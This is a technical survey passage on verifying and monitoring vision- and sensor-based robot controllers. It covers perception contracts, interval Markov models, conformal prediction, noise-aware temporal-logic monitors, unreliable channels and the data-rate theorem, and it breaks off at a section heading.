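A rangefinder's error can often be approximated by a probability distribution with a mean and a spread. When a neural network makes the estimate from a camera image, the error depends on the whole scene. In the usual model, the network adds no randomness, because the same image always produces the same estimate. The error varies with lighting, reflections, background and everything else that affects the image.

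*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly the error can grow as images get noisier. It uses Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to roll back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position, which ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, from a picture of the scene. For one position, the estimate was off by 0.01 on a clean image. Increasing random noise in the pixels raised the error to 0.25, 0.46 and then 0.58, nearly a third of the track's length.

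The error also varies with the state of the vehicle. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* gives the examples of images that blur at high speed and lidar beams that reflect away at certain angles. Simple physical models of a sensor miss such effects. A learned image generator could reproduce some of them, but verifying a controller against every pixel of its output is rarely feasible, and it is uncertain whether the generated images represent the real world well enough. The remaining approaches skip the image and describe only the error in the network's estimate. (They usually also treat the network's arithmetic as exact.)

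### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a condition on the accuracy of the estimates that is sufficient to prove the whole system safe. The engineer derives it from the safety proof and then checks whether the network meets it.

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and accelerates only when its camera's distance estimate exceeds 1.5 metres. The worst-case proof shows that accelerating is unsafe at true distances of 1.3075 metres or less, and the invariant keeps the robot more than 1 metre from the box at that speed. The contract therefore only needs to require that the estimate not exceed 1.5 metres when the true distance is between 1 and 1.3075 metres. It permits an overestimate of 20 centimetres at 1.3 metres and of 45 centimetres at 1.05 metres. At 3 metres it permits any estimate, since accelerating is safe there. A single bound for all distances would have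 had to be 19 centimetres, and a network that is poor at long range would have failed it even though its errors there are harmless.

The engineer therefore knows to collect images of boxes a little over a metre away. But the contract is still a strict bound, so if the network misses one box in ten thousand at 1.2 metres, it breaks the contract and the safety proof no longer applies. Testing can also confirm the contract only for the kinds of images in the test. Peper and colleagues object that no earlier work on perception contracts examined what happens when the scenery changes after the model has been built.

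### Interval Markov models

One approach is to assume that the network will sometimes fail and give each kind of failure a range of probabilities. If a detector misses a box in 10 of 200 test images, the observed miss rate is 5 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 9 per cent. An *interval Markov decision process* uses that range as the transition probability. A model checker then computes the probability of a safe run, assuming that each true probability takes the least favourable value in its range.

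Peper and colleagues build the model in two stages. They divide the possible states into small tiles, place the system in each tile many times, and record the network's estimates to get the probability ranges. They then use the known controller and equations of motion to work out which tiles the system could enter next. Because a tile contains many exact positions, the system may be able to enter any of several tiles, and the model checker assumes the worst of these too.

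The result is a probability inside a probability:

$$P_{\text{data}}\big[\,P_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The inner statement is that at least a share $1-\beta$ of runs are safe. The outer one accounts for the chance that unrepresentative test data produced ranges that exclude the true probabilities. A smaller $\alpha$ requires wider ranges, which let the model checker choose more harmful values, so the guaranteed share of safe runs falls.

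In the first experiment, a simulated agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint in at most 100 steps without hitting either of two barricades. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and α set to 0.05, the model guarantees success with probability at least 0.69 from the farthest starting point and 0.84 from the nearest one listed. These bounds are conservative. In a later test with the same kind of environment, the model guaranteed a success probability of only 0.58, but the agent succeeded in every simulated run, and the 99 per cent interval for its true success rate had a lower limit of 0.9947.

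Part of the gap comes from the size of the tiles. The guaranteed probability was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide and 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide. The reported figure for half-unit tiles is 0.9998, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.69 to 0.84 reported elsewhere for the same tile size and α, unless the starting point was different. The 95 per cent confidence may also be overstated. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the 576 tiles, so it seems to give 95 per cent confidence in each tile's ranges and less in all of them together.

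The second experiment uses Mountain Car with noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and it guarantees that the car reaches its goal with probability 0.9991 from two specific states. In both, the car is close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed, so it needs only a few steps. The paper reports no comparable guarantee from the bottom of the valley, where the task normally begins, and gives scalability as the method's main limitation.

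More unusually, the method includes a check for new environments. The engineer collects data in the new environment and calculates how plausible it is that the true error probabilities there still lie within the old ranges. If the detector misses 40 boxes in 200 images from a new corridor, its miss rate there is almost certainly above 9 per cent, and confidence in the old model drops to nearly zero. In the waypoint experiment, confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four unchanged environments. It was 0.0000 for all ten environments with a large constant error added to the estimates, where the agent's success rate ranged from 2.5 to 51 per cent.

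The separation is clear, but the test was easy because Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts. They could not establish whether those environments still fitted the model, yet small shifts are where an engineer would most need the check. The confidence values are also medians over the tiles. With a median of 0.78, almost half the tiles could still have very low confidence, possibly including those next to a wall. The accompanying theorem applies to their most conservative method, which uses the lowest value instead of the median.

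### When one miss makes the next more likely

Suppose the robot brakes early enough that missing a box in one image is harmless, but missing it in two successive images causes a crash. The detector's miss rate, rounded outwards, is between 0.02 and 0.10 per image. If misses are independent, the probability of two in a row is between 0.02² = 0.0004 and 0.10² = 0.01. If they are fully correlated, so that a box missed once is always missed again, the probability of two in a row equals that of a single miss, which can be as high as 0.10.

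Peper and colleagues' interval model draws the environment's random influence anew at each step, so given the state, an earlier error doesn't change the probability of a later one. Widening the intervals doesn't add dependence between errors, because even with a miss rate of 0.10 at both steps, the model checker computes a probability of 0.01 for two misses in a row. If engineers collect the images for each tile separately, they also can't detect the dependence from the data, since no two images are successive frames of one drive.

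Fully independent errors are implausible for a camera that takes ten pictures a second. A grey box against a grey wall looks nearly the same a tenth of a second later, so a network that missed it once will probably miss it again. If the chance of missing the box in any one image is at most one in ten, the chance of missing it in ten images in a row is at most one in ten billion with independent errors, but up to one in ten with fully correlated errors.

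A modeller can represent correlation between errors by adding its cause to the state. If most misses happen in dark corridors, the model can include a lighting variable that stays constant for the whole run. The logic of Bacchus and colleagues allows this, and it also lets the likelihood of a reading depend on earlier readings, because each situation contains the full history of actions. Representing the correlation makes the model larger, and the modeller has to know the cause or measure the correlation.

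### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* avoids the problem by treating a complete run as a single observation. Suppose an engineer records 19 runs and notes the largest perception error in each. If a twentieth run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so the largest error in the 19 runs bounds the errors in the next run with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds for any error distribution and any correlation between errors within a run, provided the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

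A single error bound for the whole run must be wide enough for the worst place on the route. The state-dependent version divides the states into regions and calculates a bound for each, using the largest error that each recorded run produced there. With seven regions and an overall allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, each region's bound might be allowed to fail with a probability of about 0.7 per cent. These probabilities add up to at most 5 per cent, so all seven bounds hold throughout a run with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

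A reachability tool then uses these bounds as worst-case limits and computes every state the vehicle could reach under them. If none of those states is a crash, the vehicle is safe with at least 95 per cent probability per run. A search algorithm chooses the regions to keep the bounds tight where the vehicle spends the most time and early in the run, when errors have the most time to grow. The search uses different recorded runs from those used to set the final bounds.

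*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* compares this method with an earlier one that varies the bounds over time instead of by region. The two tasks were Mountain Car with blurred images and a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. Each task had 4,000 simulated runs, half of them reserved for testing. The table gives the smallest reachable sets from each method. "Coverage" is the share of test runs in which the errors stayed within the bounds.

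| Task and method | Total size of reachable sets | Coverage | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, bounds over time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, bounds over time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, using the regions reduced the reachable sets by about a fifth, but verification took five times as long. With only two or three regions, the results were worse than the best time-based ones. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size. The more useful gain there was in the guaranteed distance from the walls, which was about 21 centimetres, compared with 20 for the older method.

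Much of the verification time goes into branching. When the set of possible states crosses a region boundary, or includes states where the controller would steer left and others where it would steer right, the tool has to follow each case separately. Merging similar branches into one larger set reduces the number of cases. Limiting the racing car's verification to 25 branches per step cut the time to 49 hours, but the guaranteed distance from the walls fell to 9 centimetres. With 50 branches, the distance was back to almost 20 centimetres.

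The blurred images in the Mountain Car study represent poor lighting or a degraded camera. The network was not trained on them, but the runs used to set the error bounds contained the same blur. The experiment therefore shows that the method can give valid bounds for a network working outside its training conditions, provided the engineer has already recorded runs under the new conditions. A kind of blur that first appears after deployment would break exchangeability.

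### Probabilities or worst-case bounds?

Supporters of probabilistic models object that a bound doesn't account for how often an error occurs or how many readings agree. A wide bound can also rule out every safe controller, as with the pool's sensor. Tumova and colleagues warn that too narrow a limit on a disturbance such as an ocean current might lead to catastrophic failure.

Defenders of worst-case bounds reply that a probability also has to be justified, which takes representative data and often an assumption of independence. In the example of the two missed images, that assumption changed the answer by a factor of ten. A bound needs neither, because a proof that covers every sequence of errors within the bound also covers correlated ones. A guarantee of 95 per cent per run is also weak for a machine in daily use. A robot that makes 200 trips a day could exceed its error bounds on ten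 of them, although most such errors might do no harm.

Conformal prediction resolves the objection about independence within a run, and the validation step in the interval model at least tests whether old data still apply. Both need a great deal of data to certify very small failure probabilities. With $N$ recorded runs, the ranking argument cannot certify a failure probability below $1/(N+1)$ for one region. The Mountain Car study used 1,500 runs to set its bounds, so with seven regions it could not have certified more than about 99.5 per cent per run. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would take about a million runs for a single region, all recorded under the conditions in which the car will later drive.

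Worst-case methods partly solve the problem of where the bound comes from. For an underwater vehicle, Tumova and colleagues compute the largest disturbance under which some controller can still complete the task, rather than assuming a limit on the currents. The operator then compares that figure with the currents on the day. A perception contract does much the same for a camera, but the comparison is harder because the operator can measure a current before launch but can't measure how wrong a network will be about the next image.

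For the robot in the corridor, the better choice depends on the sensor. For a laser rangefinder, the physics of the device and a series of measurements can make a 10-centimetre limit on the error credible, and the worst-case proof then gives the stronger guarantee. A camera network has no such limit, so it is more honest to claim a probability backed by recorded runs. If 99.5 per cent is not enough, analysing the same runs further won't raise it, and the robot needs another source of information about the box, preferably one that doesn't fail in the same lighting conditions.

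## Can a monitor tell from imperfect measurements whether a rule was broken?

Unlike a proof, which covers runs that have not happened yet, a monitor checks one actual run, usually from readings as imperfect as the controller's. When a reading is close to a limit, the monitor may be unable to tell whether the robot broke that limit. Engineers can make such cases rarer by describing the errors more precisely, in particular by stating which part of an error stays the same from one reading to the next.

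### The margin by which a run keeps a rule

Linear temporal logic gives a run only a yes or a no. *Signal temporal logic* is a related language for quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements have the form $f(x) > 0$, and its operators carry time limits, so $\Box_{[0,2]}$ means "at every moment in the next 2 seconds". Every formula also has a *robustness value* ρ, the margin by which a signal meets the formula. A negative value means that the signal breaks it. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the recursive definition:

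$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x)>0,\,x,\,t) &= f(x(t))\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,x,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\,x,\,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,x,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,\,x,\,t),\ \rho(\psi,\,x,\,t)\big)\\
\rho(\Box_I\,\varphi,\,x,\,t) &= \inf_{t'\in t+I}\rho(\varphi,\,x,\,t')\\
\rho(\Diamond_I\,\varphi,\,x,\,t) &= \sup_{t'\in t+I}\rho(\varphi,\,x,\,t')
\end{aligned}$$

For a finite list of readings, "always" takes the smallest margin in the time window and "eventually" takes the largest.

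Suppose a robot inspects a box. For 2 seconds it must stay more than 0.5 metres away, and at some point in that time it must come within 1 metre. It takes a reading every half second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported distance (m) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Margin for $d > 0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Margin for $d < 1$ | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

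The "always" rule has a robustness of 0.2, the smallest number in its row. The "eventually" rule has a robustness of 0.3, the largest in its row. Together they have a robustness of 0.2.

This number gives a guarantee against additive noise. If every reading is off by at most 0.1 metres, every margin in the table is off by at most 0.1, and so is any minimum or maximum of them. The true robustness is therefore at least 0.1, and the robot kept both rules whenever it took a reading. What happened between readings depends on how far the robot can move in half a second. Almagor and Kupferman's result about graded specifications uses the same argument. If a formula multiplies the reading, the error is multiplied too, so a condition on $2d$ needs twice the margin.

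A live monitor has to report a result before the window closes. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every robustness value the finished run could still have. If the rangefinder can report anything from 0 to 4 metres, a future margin for $d > 0.5$ can be anything from −0.5 to 3.5. After the first three readings in the table, the interval for the "always" rule is −0.5 to 0.4. If the next reading were 0.4 metres, the upper end would become negative, and the monitor could report a violation without waiting for the rest. In most of their experiments, stopping simulations this way cut running time by 10 to 20 per cent. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library that generates both live and after-the-fact monitors of this kind.

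The robustness value does not show whether one cause could explain several bad readings. For example, a robot that shuttles along a warehouse aisle must be at least 5 metres along it at the first check and back within 1 metre of the start at the second. Readings of 4.5 and 0.5 give margins of −0.5 and 0.5, and readings of 4.5 and 1.5 give −0.5 twice, so both runs have a robustness of −0.5. If the positioning system always reads half a metre low, the true positions in the first run were 5 and 1, which meet both requirements. No constant error could mean that the second run met both, because any shift that corrects one reading makes the other worse.

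### Replacing each number with an interval

The most direct way to monitor with noisy readings is to replace each reading with the range of true values it allows. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) carries these ranges through the recursive definition of robustness to obtain its lowest and highest possible values. The verdict is "true" if both are at least zero, "false" if both are negative, and "undefined" otherwise. With an error of up to 0.3 metres, the "always" rule in the table has a robustness between −0.1 and 0.5, so the verdict is "undefined".

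Baird and colleagues prove that the true robustness always lies inside the computed interval, so every "true" or "false" verdict is correct. They found that existing monitoring software needs few changes and little extra computing time to use this method. The method also covers uncertainty in the rule itself, such as an obstacle whose size the engineer knows only roughly.

The computed interval can be wider than necessary, though. The statement "the distance is at least 1 metre, or it is not" is true of every run. But if the distance lies between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, each half of the statement has a margin between −0.1 and 0.1. The computed range for the larger margin is the same, so the verdict is "undefined". This happens because the calculation treats the two halves as though they concerned different distances. Baird and colleagues prove that the interval is as narrow as possible for formulas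 without negation whose basic conditions have margins that never fall as the signal rises. This result assumes that the errors in the readings vary independently of one another.

This weakness of interval arithmetic is the *dependency problem*. Subtracting a number from itself gives 0, whatever the number is. But if $x$ lies somewhere in $[-10, 10]$, interval arithmetic computes

$$x - x \in [-10,10]-[-10,10]=[-20,20]$$

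because it has no record that both intervals describe the same $x$. Monitors run into this problem whenever they add up measurements that share an error.

### A fixed offset and a fresh error

Sensor errors usually do share something, such as the effect of poor calibration. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore split the error into two parts:

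$$\hat x_t = x_t + o + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the true value at time $t$ and $\hat x_t$ is the reported value. The offset $o$ is unknown but constant throughout the run, while $e_t$ is a new error for each reading. $o$ and $e_t$ have separate limits, which correspond to what the measurement standard ISO 5725 calls trueness and precision. Manufacturers routinely print both limits on data sheets.

Suppose the warehouse robot's positioning system has an offset of at most 0.9 metres and a random error of at most 0.1 metres. An interval monitor adds these to get an error of up to 1 metre either way. When the reading is 4.5 and the rule requires at least 5, the true position could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5. When the reading is 1.5 and the rule allows at most 1, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. Both ranges include permitted positions, so the monitor leaves both checks undecided.

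Keeping the offset as a single unknown gives a different answer. For the robot to have kept the rule both times, the errors must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
4.5 - o - e_1 \ge 5 &\quad\Rightarrow\quad o \le -0.5 - e_1 \le -0.4\\
1.5 - o - e_2 \le 1 &\quad\Rightarrow\quad o \ge 0.5 - e_2 \ge 0.4
\end{aligned}$$

The robot followed the rule at the first check only if the offset was −0.4 or lower, and at the second only if it was 0.4 or higher. No single offset meets both conditions, so the robot broke the rule at least once, but the readings don't determine at which check.

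To automate this reasoning, Finkbeiner and colleagues translate the readings, the error limits and the formula into constraints for a *satisfiability modulo theories solver*, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic conditions have a common solution. The solver searches for true values that fit the readings and satisfy the formula, and separately for true values that fit the readings and break it. If only one search succeeds, the verdict is certain. If both succeed, it is "inconclusive". They prove that this monitor is exact, meaning it always gives an answer, never gives a wrong one, and reports "inconclusive" only when the readings are compatible with both possibilities.

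The paper's first worked example contains an error, although the method is unaffected. A value must stay between 2 and 5, the offset and the random error can each be up to 0.5, and two of the readings are 5.7 and 2.6. According to the paper, these two readings prove a violation. But with an offset of 0.3 and random errors of 0.4 and 0, the true values would be 5.0 and 2.3, both allowed. Readings of 5.7 and 1.6 would have proved a violation.

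A second version of the monitor adds equations of motion, so it can reason about moments without a reading. In the example, two quantities rotate around each other by an eighth of a turn per step, with small disturbances. The sensor reads one of them at the first and fifth steps, and the rule requires that quantity to stay at 0.2 or above throughout. One general-purpose solver proved a violation in about 300 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, and another took 9.4 milliseconds on a faster machine. These times suggest that the monitor could run live on small problems, but the example shows little about sensing, because no run could have kept the rule, whatever the sensor reported. After four steps the system has made half a turn, which reverses the quantity's sign, apart from disturbances that add up to at most 0.24.

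Exact monitoring with imperfect measurements can be slow in the worst case. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, whereas exact readings can be checked quickly. Their proof uses readings that are all zero, with error margins that allow each true value to be positive or negative. They argue that such cases matter little in practice because nobody would pay for sensors that provide no information.

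A referee of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* raised a more practical objection, asking how anyone would know which part of an error is offset and which part is random, and whether the method is still sound if the figures are guesses. The published paper assumes that the sensor meets its data sheet, and every verdict depends on that assumption. The referee's concern is justified in the warehouse case. If the offset and the random error can each be up to 0.5 metres, the maximum total error is still 1 metre, but the contradiction disappears because an offset of 0 with random errors of −0.5 and 0.5 metres explains both readings.

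If the offset stays constant, the contradiction depends only on the limit for the random error, which must be below 0.5 metres. The limit on the offset could be 10 metres without changing the verdict, so the engineer doesn't need to know how badly the sensor is calibrated. But a sensor whose offset drifts from −0.4 to 0.4 metres as it warms up could produce both readings on a run that broke no rule.

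### RLola: tracking errors with symbols

Signal temporal logic is well suited to rules about when a quantity may cross a limit, but many monitors have to calculate something first, such as a position from a series of movements. *Stream-based* monitors turn streams of readings into streams of calculated values and raise an alarm when a value meets a trigger condition. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) applies the offset model to these monitors through RLola, an extension of Lola, an existing language that treats all readings as exact.

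RLola represents each unknown error with a *slack variable*, a symbol that stands for some number between −1 and 1. A reading with an error of up to 10 becomes $x + 10\epsilon$. Subtracting it from itself gives

$$(x+10\epsilon)-(x+10\epsilon)=0$$

because the symbol records that both errors are the same. A fixed offset gets one slack variable for the whole run, and random errors get a new one for each reading.

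The main example is a robot that moves along rails in a warehouse and calculates its position by adding up measured distances. Its direction is always known exactly. Each distance has an offset of up to 0.9 and a random error of up to 0.1, as in the shuttle case. Suppose the robot makes three movements forward and three back. The offset is added three times and subtracted three times, so it cancels. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the six random errors, which can add up to 0.6. Interval arithmetic would add both errors at every movement and give 6.0, ten times as much.

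### Constant memory during a run

Storing a new slack variable for every reading would eventually fill the monitor's memory, but the robot's monitor doesn't need to keep them all. The six random errors affect the robot's position only through their sum, which can take any value between −0.6 and 0.6. A single slack variable multiplied by 0.6 has the same range, so the monitor can store a count of movements instead of a list of errors.

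Merging is exact only if the errors always occur together in the same proportions. Suppose one output doubles each reading and adds it to a running total, and another does the same but triples each reading. After three readings with errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the first total contains an error of $2(e_1+e_2+e_3)$ and the second an error of $3(e_1+e_2+e_3)$, so one merged variable can represent the sum in both. If the second output uses only every other reading, the proportions differ between odd and even readings, and the monitor needs a separate merged variable for each group. Conditional rules similarly multiply the number of groups, but the number stays fixed however long the run lasts.

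Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this works for a class of programs. Each output must be a sum of readings and errors, each multiplied by a constant, plus at most one earlier output value. Every feedback loop through an output must reach equally far back in time. A program may also choose between such sums conditionally. The class includes the warehouse robot's position but excludes the Fibonacci sequence, in which each value depends on the previous two. Other programs can use interval arithmetic, which gives wider ranges.

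A live monitor also needs a way to handle a range that straddles a limit. RLola lets the engineer set what percentage of the range must lie beyond the limit to trigger an alarm. In the warehouse example, the alarm goes off if more than 65 per cent of the possible positions lie beyond the limit. This percentage is not a probability, since a sum of many random errors usually falls nearer the middle of the range than the ends.

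Applied to the two checks in the shuttle case, the percentage rule can raise an alarm without proof of a violation, or raise none when a violation is provable. A reading of 4.5 leaves 75 per cent of the range below the required 5 metres, so the alarm goes off at once, although that reading alone doesn't prove a violation. Readings of 4.75 and 1.25 each leave 62.5 per cent of the range on the wrong side, so there is no alarm. But for the shuttle to have passed both checks, the offset would have to be at most −0.15 and also at least 0.15. No offset can do both, so the two readings together prove a violation.

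### Checking a complete log

The live monitor misses the second case because it discards old equations to save memory. After a run, RLola can translate the whole log into constraints for a solver, with one variable for the offset and one for each random error. The solver searches for a sequence of true values that fits every reading and never sets off an alarm. If no such sequence exists, the robot broke a rule.

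When the solver finds a suitable sequence, RLola counts the specification as satisfied, even though the robot may still have broken a rule. Proving that it followed every rule would require a second search, like the one in the 2022 method, for a compatible run that breaks one.

The evaluation used two sets of data. For the warehouse robot, Finkbeiner and colleagues generated a run that satisfied the specification, added noise according to their error model, and compared the possible positions each method computed. The interval method gave the widest range because it added the offset on both outward and return movements. The constant-memory method gave a narrower range, and the solver's was narrower still because it kept only positions compatible with the limits. The comparison shows how much precision each method preserves when the error model is correct, but not how well the model fits a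 real positioning system or how many actual violations each method would catch.

The ordinary Lola monitor without error tracking was fastest, followed by the interval method and then the constant-memory method. The running time of all three grew in proportion to the length of the run, while the solver's appeared to grow exponentially.

The other data came from a car's test drive, and the monitor had to check whether the journey met the conditions for a valid emissions test. Finkbeiner and colleagues marked a varying share of the measurements as uncertain and varied the size of the error. The constant-memory monitor still reached the expected verdict in most low-noise settings. Most of its failures came from a rule that the car may exceed 145 km/h for no more than 3 per cent of its motorway driving. The recorded car often travelled at about 140 km/h, so a small error made the verdict uncertain.

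The solver did not finish the full log of about 5,500 entries within an hour, so Finkbeiner and colleagues measured its speed on the first 200. On those entries, the running times of both methods grew roughly in proportion to the number of uncertain measurements, and the solver was always slower. A robot that takes ten readings a second produces 5,500 in about nine minutes. Using the solver on a whole day's log would require speeding it up or dividing the log into short sections, but dividing the log could separate readings that contradict each other.

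### When messages arrive altered, late or not at all

RLola assumes that every reading arrives, in the right order, with an error of limited size. This may not hold when the monitor runs on another machine. For example, messages from NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars reach Earth out of order, and some low-priority ones arrive days late. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) ask which rules a monitor can still check under such conditions.

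They describe a run as a sequence of events and a channel fault as a change to that sequence. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four basic faults, illustrated here with a robot that sends "start, brake, dock":

| Fault | Effect on the sequence | Possible received sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Deletes one event | start, dock |
| Corruption | Replaces one event with any other | start, touch, dock |
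| Reordering | Swaps two neighbouring events | brake, start, dock |
| Stutter | Repeats one event | start, brake, brake, dock |

A long delay amounts to several swaps in a row. A rule is *immune* to a fault if the fault never changes the monitor's verdict. Even if a rule is not immune, a particular verdict can be *trustworthy*, meaning it is certain to be correct despite the fault.

"The robot eventually docks" is immune to reordering and stutter, because neither changes whether a sequence contains a "dock". It is not immune to loss, because a channel that loses messages can delete the only "dock". But if a "dock" message arrives, the robot must have sent it, so the verdict "true" is trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a monitor for "the robot never touches the box" can miss a collision over a lossy channel but can't report one that didn't happen.

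A monitor can't check the rule "the robot brakes before it touches the box" over a channel that reorders messages. If the monitor receives "brake, touch", the robot may have sent "touch, brake", and vice versa, so once both messages have arrived, neither a "true" nor a "false" verdict is trustworthy. Time stamps from a reliable clock would let the monitor restore the order. Even over a perfect channel, a monitor can't check some other rules, such as whether a robot will keep returning to its charger forever, because it only ever has a finite log.

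Kauffman and colleagues prove that a rule immune to one fault of a given kind is immune to any number of them, and that the same holds for trustworthy verdicts. An engineer therefore only has to examine sequences that differ by a single fault. Their algorithm for testing immunity is efficient when a certain parameter of the problem is small. They report that many of the most common rules pass the test for at least some unreliable channels. Ferguson and colleagues point out that researchers have defined immunity and trustworthiness in several ways that don't appear to be equivalent, and propose a logic for comparing the definitions.

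Loss can also cause false alarms if a rule requires something to have happened. If the channel drops the "brake" message, a robot that braked correctly and then touched the box appears to have broken the ordering rule. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) constructs monitors that avoid these false alarms by accounting for possible losses. It also applies the method to events that a monitor skips on purpose to save time and memory.

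Corruption is the most damaging of the four faults. It can replace any event with any other, any number of times, so a received sequence of ten messages could have started as any other sequence of ten. A monitor can therefore trust only a verdict that would be the same for all of those sequences, and it could reach that verdict without reading any messages. A noisy sensor also alters its readings, but only within a limit, which is why a monitor can prove a violation from readings of 4.5 and 1.5.

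## How do limited bandwidth, delay and lost messages enter a model?

A controller has to choose an action at every step, even when messages fail to arrive, whereas a monitor can leave its verdict open. Models of a controller's communication link usually describe its faults by the size of the rounding step, the longest delay and the largest number of consecutive messages that can be lost. A proof based on these bounds applies only while the real link stays within them. The *data-rate theorem* gives a minimum link capacity below which no controller can stabilise an unstable system, whatever encoding it uses.

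### Coarse readings and old readings

Suppose the robot's rangefinder sends distances from 0 to 10 metres as 8-bit numbers. Eight bits distinguish 256 values, so the values lie about 0.04 metres apart. If the sensor rounds to the nearest value, the error is at most 2 centimetres. If it always rounds down, the reported distance never exceeds the true one, so the robot needs no extra margin and merely brakes up to 4 centimetres early. (Rounding inside the controller's own arithmetic is a separate source of error.)

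Delay can cause a larger error than rounding. At 2 metres per second, a message 0.2 seconds old overstates the distance by 0.4 metres, ten times the rounding step. If the message carries a time stamp and the controller has a record of the robot's speed, the controller can subtract the distance covered since the measurement. Otherwise the braking threshold has to include the full 0.4 metres.

On a slow link, reducing one of these errors increases the other. The table shows this for a link that carries 100 bits per second, a robot that again moves at 2 metres per second, and a sensor that rounds to the nearest value.

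| Bits per reading | Largest rounding error | Distance covered during sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.3 cm | 8 cm | 39.3 cm |
| 6 | 7.8 cm | 12 cm | 19.8 cm |
| 8 | 2.0 cm | 16 cm | 18.0 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 cm | 20 cm | 20.5 cm |

Ten bits give a more precise reading than eight, but by the time it arrives it is less accurate.

### The data-rate theorem

A robot that stops in front of a box stays where it is. Other systems drift away from their target unless something corrects them, as a two-wheeled balancing robot does when it starts to tip. The simplest model of such a system is

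$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k)$$

where $x(k)$ is the deviation from the target at step $k$, $u(k)$ is the controller's correction, and $a$ is the factor by which an uncorrected deviation grows. The controller learns about $x$ only through messages of $R$ bits, one per step.

Suppose the controller has narrowed $x$ down to an interval. During one step the interval becomes $|a|$ times as long, and the correction can shift it but can't shorten it. A message of $R$ bits can identify one of $2^R$ equal parts of the interval. Each step therefore multiplies the length by $|a|/2^R$, and the uncertainty shrinks if

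$$R > \log_2 |a|$$

No other code can get below this limit. After $k$ steps, the controller has received one of at most $2^{Rk}$ message sequences, and each sequence produces one fixed series of corrections. Starting deviations that produce the same messages receive the same corrections, so the gaps between them grow by a factor of $|a|^k$. If the possible starting deviations fill an interval of length $L$, at least one group of deviations that share a message sequence has a spread of $L/2^{Rk}$ or more, which grows to at least $L(|a|/2^R)^k$. When $2^R < |a|$, that spread increases without bound.

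For $a = 4$, the threshold is 2 bits. In the table, the initial deviation is at most 1 metre. The last column adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 metres in either direction at each step, so a bound of $C$ on the deviation becomes $4C/2^R + 0.1$ after one step.

| Bits per step | Growth factor | Bound after three steps, no disturbance | Bound in the long run, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
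| 1 | 2 | 8 m | No limit |
| 2 | 1 | 1 m | No limit; rises by 0.1 m per step |
| 3 | ½ | 0.125 m | 0.2 m |

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) counts distinct messages instead of bits and shows that the minimum needed per step is the whole-number part of $a$, plus one. For $a = 4$, the minimum is five messages, one more than two bits can encode. With five messages and the same disturbance, the deviation stays within 0.5 metres in the long run.

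According to Kostina and colleagues, many realistic systems have a gain between 1 and 2, for which one bit per step is enough. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity*, give an example with $a = 3/2$ and disturbances of up to ½. The sensor sends only the sign of $x$, and the controller subtracts 3/2 if $x$ is positive and adds 3/2 otherwise. If $x$ is between 0 and 2, the gain and disturbance move it to between −½ and 3½, and the correction brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative $x$, so the deviation stays between −2 and 2.

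The theorem applies only if the disturbance or the starting state can take any value in a range. Sahai and Mitter mention an exception for $a = 4$ in which the disturbance is always +1 or −1. If the system starts at zero, one bit can report which value occurred, and the controller can cancel its effect. A modeller who simplifies a disturbance to two values can therefore prove that a link is adequate in the model when it is inadequate for the real disturbance.

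*Control Capacity* (2017) explains the same threshold with binary digits. Multiplying a number by 4 moves its digits two places to the left. At each step, two digits that were too small to matter, including digits that come from noise, therefore become significant. The controller can cancel only the digits it receives, so it must receive at least two per step.

### The general form

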